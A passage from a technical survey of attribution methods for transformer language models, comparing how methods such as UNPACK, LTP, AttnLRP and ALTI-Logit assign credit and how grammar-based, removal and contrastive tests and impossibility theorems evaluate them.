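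UNPACK also freezes normalisation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does the same, and it also treats attention and the nonlinear steps in MLPs as constants when it traces connections between features.

### Sending the target backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* describes another way to combine the three paths. Its method, LTP, starts with the direction that raises the target token's logit and carries this direction back through the layers. At each point, it computes an *effective target*, a direction whose dot product with a component's output gives that component's score. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every token, head and neuron.

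LTP gives a weight of 1/2 to the value path and 1/4 each to the query and key paths. It also splits credit equally between the two factors of a gated MLP. These proportions match AttnLRP's half-and-half rule. The paper presents them as the natural choice when we know nothing about the task.

Unlike UNPACK, LTP updates the direction whenever it passes through keys or queries, so it measures what the later head read from an earlier component. It also uses the softmax gradient. The table compares the methods on the induction head, where that gradient is small because the head already gives B nearly all its attention.

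| | First A | B | C | Last A | Missing credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 5.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNPACK | 1.01 | 2.78 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| LTP | 0.12 | 2.92 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 2.40 |
| Effect of replacing the token | 4.19 | 5.69 | 0 | 4.19 | – |

UNPACK gives the first A much more credit because it doesn't account for how strongly the attention weight responds to the score. LTP does, but only for tiny changes, and its token scores leave out over two-fifths of the logit. The paper also reports losses in real models. LTP's error was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input, on a measure of how far the token scores are from adding up to the logit.

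The paper also tested how the path weights affect the results in Llama 3.1 8B. The test score is higher when removing the top-ranked items destroys the prediction and keeping only those items preserves it. The table shows the results for different value path shares, with the query and key paths splitting the rest equally.

| Share given to values | Tokens in film reviews | Heads and neurons in the two-name task |
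|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 54.1 |
| 1/2 | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 29.1 |

Following values alone did worse than the balanced weights on both tasks, which is good evidence that keys and queries add useful information. The UNPACK experiments did not include this comparison. But the balanced weights are not always best. Giving 90% of the MLP credit to the gates, while keeping attention balanced, raised the component score from 87.7 to 153.4.

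LTP's scores for 1,024 heads correlated at 0.80 with exact activation patching on the two-name task, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, perhaps because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. LTP is useful for finding the important heads quickly. Because it attributes a single logit, it can miss components that help by lowering a competitor's logit. We could use a logit difference as the target instead.

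### A working procedure

Because the analyst chooses the path weights, it is safer to report what information a head moved separately from why it attended to that position. A combined score can still suggest which heads to examine. The following steps use the methods described so far.

1. Fix the target before looking at any scores. Use a logit difference to explain the choice between two names, or the centred logit to explain why the model predicted a name at all.

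2. Check that the sum closes. With the final normalisation scale frozen, the embedding, heads, MLPs and biases should add up to the model's actual logit difference. A gap reveals a missing term or a mistake in the code. If the method loses credit on purpose, as UNPACK and LTP do, report how much. A sum that closes doesn't show that the credit went to the right places.

3. Split each head's contribution by source position. This shows which heads directly raised or lowered the target and where they read from. It misses heads that act through later components, so use LTP or patching to look for those as well. It also can't show which words supplied the information at a source position.

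4. Trace the values back to the input with attention frozen, using DecompX or relevance propagation with constant attention weights. This shows which tokens supplied the content that reached the logit. A token that only helped a head find that content may get no credit.

5. Explain the scores of the few heads that matter most. Compare the position a head attended to with its strongest competitor, and split the difference between their scores into features or earlier components. This shows what drew the head to one position over the other. The terms are in units of attention score, so converting them into logits requires a comparison run or a choice of path weights.

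6. Intervene on the explanation. Replace the suspected signal only in the head's keys or queries and leave its values alone, then do the reverse, then replace both. If the first change lowers the target, the model relied on that signal to direct its attention, at least for this replacement. If nothing changes, the explanation may be wrong, or another head may have taken over, so repeat the test with the likely backups held at their original outputs.

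## How are these methods tested, and which do best?

Nobody knows exactly how a trained model reached a prediction, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They either compare the highlighted tokens with the words that should matter according to the rules of grammar, or remove the highlighted tokens and measure how much the output changes. No method does best on both tests or on every model, and small decisions about how to run a test can reverse the ranking.

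### Agreement with grammar

Arras and colleagues built a test from Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "A report about the Impressionists". A decoder reads the sentence up to the verb, and the attribution explains the logit of the verb form the model prefers minus the logit of the other form. A parser identified the subjects, and about 28,600 sentences remained for each decoder family after filtering. The test counted only sentences where the model chose the right form.

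The test assumes that a model which gets the verb right relied on the subject. This is likely, because the nouns in between favour the wrong form. But 67% of the correct verbs are plural, so a model that always chose the plural would often be right without using the subject. The answer key also lists only the subject, so a method would lose points for crediting "A" in our example, even though "A" is also evidence that the subject is singular.

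Suppose a method gives the five words of the example scores of +0.1, +0.5, +0.8, −0.1 and −0.3. The subject, "report", has the second-highest score. Arras and colleagues used four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the subject is among the top two tokens | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank | 0.50 |
| Relevance mass | The subject's share of all positive credit | 0.36 |
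| Per-token accuracy | The share of tokens with the expected sign (positive for the subject, zero or negative elsewhere) | 0.60 |

The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank for four decoders. LRP here treats attention weights as constants, and "gradient size" ignores the gradient's sign.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
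| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit does best on both GPT-2 models, and AttnLRP does best on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two families have mostly similar components. In their sample heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the beginning-of-text marker as well as to the subject. If the marker ranks first and the subject second, the subject scores only 0.5, which may partly explain ALTI-Logit's lower result on Llama. This does not explain why AttnLRP did so much better on Llama than on GPT-2.

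The metrics don't fully agree either. On both GPT-2 models, LRP put slightly more of its positive credit on the subject than ALTI-Logit did, despite ranking the subject lower on average. By per-token accuracy, gradient times input scored highest on every decoder, at 0.51 to 0.61. Random scores get 0.50, and all the other methods did worse than that. Arras and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to expect the sign of the credit to switch between the subject and everything else, since a good attribution can apparently give positive credit to many other words.

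Errors in the answer key can matter as much as the choice of method. Ferrando and colleagues used a similar test when they introduced ALTI-Logit, and reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small. Arras and colleagues found that the answer key for that test marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. In "When critics complain, the report about the Impressionists", for example, the marked answer would have been "critics". With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81. That increase is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model.

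### Removing the highlighted tokens

A removal test needs no answer key. Chen and colleagues used one to compare UNPACK with three other methods on GPT-2 Small. They took 300 sentences of ordinary text, each 8 to 45 tokens long, and removed tokens one after another by setting their embeddings to zero. They did this twice for each method, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant, and recorded the probability of the model's original prediction after each removal. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

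| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Least relevant first | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly in the first row and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. In the example it is (0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.20. These were the results on the 300 sentences:

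| Method | Mean area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

AttnLRP beats LRP with constant weights here but lost to it on the same model in the grammar test. The two tests use different texts and measure different things, so both results can be right.

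A removal test is informative only if the model's response to a damaged input shows what it relied on in the intact one. As with ablation, the model may respond to damaged input in ways it never would to real text. The test also measures causal effects, which puts methods that follow only values at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of an induction head reading A B C A, frozen attention gives the first A no credit. The least-relevant-first run would therefore remove that A early and the prediction would collapse, even though the attribution correctly describes what the head moved.

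Huang and Chan separate these two questions by running removal tests with both *dynamic routing*, where the model recomputes its attention for the damaged input, and *fixed routing*, where the attention weights stay frozen. Under fixed routing, removing the first A would not hurt the prediction, and the value-only attribution would pass.

Several details of Chen and colleagues' setup affected the results. They kept only sentences in which the model predicted a word with a probability of at least 0.1. Without this filter, two-thirds of the predictions were line breaks or punctuation, which become more likely as the context is destroyed. They also had to choose a target, the number to attribute. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so AttnLRP's scores for a raw logit added up to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, which inverted the heatmap. Only 6% of sentences then had a positive area,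 compared with 99% when the target was the centred logit, so a careless choice of target can make a good method look much worse than random.

The ranking used in the removal test excluded the beginning-of-text marker because it is an attention sink, so the test could not penalize a method for giving the marker too much credit. A variant of UNPACK that divides credit using only attention weights and neuron activations gave the marker the most credit on 32% of the prompts about two names, while the standard version never did.

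The test also uses only the order of the scores, not their size. When Chen and colleagues varied the floor that limits UNPACK's credits, every setting from 0.2 to 2 gave a positive area on all 15 prompts they tried, even though the amounts of credit differed. With no floor and exact conservation, only 53% of the prompts had a positive area, about what a random ranking would give.

### A method that ignores the prediction

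Information Flow Routes almost ties for first place even though its scores don't depend on which predicted token we are explaining. It can do this because the removal test always tracks the model's top prediction, and removing a token that supplies much of the final vector usually makes that prediction less likely. The test can therefore show whether a method finds the tokens that matter most overall, but not whether it identifies which predictions each one supports.

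A contrastive test could detect whether a method takes the target into account. When the model has to choose between "has" and "have", a method that ignores the target might rank "report" and "Impressionists" equally high. But removing "report" should lower the logit of "has" relative to "have", while removing "Impressionists" should raise it.

Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison using names. In a control sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", they measured how much of the positive credit went to "Kate" when the target was "Kate" over "Mary", and again when it was "John" over "Mary". The last column gives the credit that the second "John" received in the original task.

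| Method | "Kate", explaining "Kate" | "Kate", explaining "John" | Second "John", explaining "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 23.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | −4.3% | 2.1% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 73.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

The first three methods give "Kate" far more credit for predicting "Kate" than for predicting "John". Information Flow Routes gives it 7.2% for both, a failure that did not show up in the removal test. AttnLRP separates the two targets by 59 percentage points and UNPACK by 15, though UNPACK did better in the removal test. However, Chen and colleagues point out that no one knows how large these shares should be, so a bigger gap is not necessarily better.

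### When higher scores win automatically

Removing whole tokens in order depends heavily on the top few. Two existing metrics, *Soft-NS* and *Soft-NC*, use all the scores instead, after scaling them to lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and checks how much of the original output survives. Soft-NC removes each word with that probability and checks how much the output changes. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the new and original output distributions, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when the whole input is zero, the metrics are

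$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad\text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on both tests just by giving every word a high score, because it then keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second. On IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM kept 62, and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, well above the 0.089 of integrated gradients and close to Grad-ELLM's 0.138.

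Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^\alpha=\pi$$

for a text of $m$ words. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 would keep 2.8 of four words on average. To keep half of them, we square the scores, which gives 0.64, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36. The order of the words stays the same, and the sum is now exactly 2. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

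With this correction, random scores have the lowest average Soft-NS on both Llama and Mistral, as they should. No method clearly wins on Soft-NS. On Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM has the highest average for both models, at 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. *DeepLIFT*, which compares neuron activations with those on a reference input, comes second with 0.887 and 0.517.

The Llama result depends on one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ, while no method exceeded 0.82 on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on Llama is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention weights from the last layer. On Mistral, random scores averaged 0.499, the same as integrated gradients and slightly better than gradient times input.

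Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about one half. The models may need a lot of context to do these tasks at all, or the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and the second would be a serious problem for anyone who reads only the brightest words in a heatmap.

### Explaining real failures

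Most of these tests use short texts and predictions that the model got right. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, instead applied AttnLRP to wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path, then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits. Four language models proposed candidates for the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed.

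| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Overall, only about a fifth of the failures were usable. Contrastive attribution needs an error that replacing a single token would fix, and many real errors can't be fixed that way. This was the main obstacle on IFEval and GAIA2, where it ruled out about two-thirds of cases.

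In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues found a likely reason for the failure in the token scores. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have been right. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but AttnLRP gave that word no negative score. In a larger Qwen3 model, the same word had a clearly negative score.

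Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the MATH failures, even after tracing the scores through the layers. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it ranked "0" above the correct "1" as the next digit. Token scores can show that the model used the numbers in the problem, but not where its arithmetic went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that finding the error would require tracing individual neurons.

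Like the grammar test, these explanations depend on people who already know which words should matter. A removal test provides some independent support. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from its error. This checks the words that drove the mistake but not those the model supposedly neglected. The choice of alternative token made only a modest difference. When Tan and colleagues tried other alternatives for 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the top ten supporting tokens stayed the same.

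They also ran larger models on the smallest model's IFEval failures. The larger models usually preferred the right token, and the scores of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became more negative. Some of this shift follows from the method, because the scores divide up a logit difference that had moved towards the right token. The change in the instruction's score is more informative because it suggests the larger models made better use of the words that stated the rule. In cases the larger models still got wrong, the scores hardly changed with model size.

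### What exact sums can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can do no better than guessing at some of the questions people use them to answer. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, which here can be one input or an average over many. A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of functions that each use one input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

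The reason is easy to see with a single feature. The earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat gets a score of 1 at $x=3$ with a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the same score for any function that equals 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=3$:

| Function | Score at $x=3$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily as $x/3$ | 1 | Output rises |
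| Rises to 2 at $x=2$, then falls to 1 at $x=3$ and keeps falling | 1 | Output falls |

We therefore can't predict from the score alone what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to models with many features. For any model, they can construct another that behaves identically near $x$ but differently elsewhere, so that the feature gets any score they choose.

They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let the *sensitivity* be the test's lowest probability of answering "falling" for any falling model, and the *specificity* its lowest probability of answering "rising" for any rising model. Then

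$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip reaches this limit with 0.5 for both. A test that detects every falling model at least 90% of the time must also call some rising model "falling" at least 90% of the time.

The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes we are asking about, as an embedding of zeros normally does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent functions, as moderately sized neural networks are. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a score might still be informative for the models that training produces.

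Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not on language models. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to nearby inputs, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images.

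Of the methods described here, the theorem applies directly to integrated gradients when we use it to score inputs. It does not cover plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which are not complete. The token scores from AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit are not complete either, because AttnLRP loses credit at the softmax and ALTI-Logit keeps separate terms for the MLPs. The theorem also doesn't directly cover DecompX or LRP with constant attention weights. Both can divide a logit exactly, but not its difference from a baseline, and their scores depend on the network's internal steps as well as on the function it computes. Direct logit attribution is excluded because it scores components, not inputs.

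Methods that fall outside the theorem can still be unreliable for these questions. Those that freeze attention, for example, still miss the first A in the induction example. Other theorems have different conditions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose we want to know whether changing any of ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A specific question about a prompt can take far fewer runs. To see whether the model chooses "has" over "have"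 because "report" is singular, we can change it to "reports" and run the model once more.
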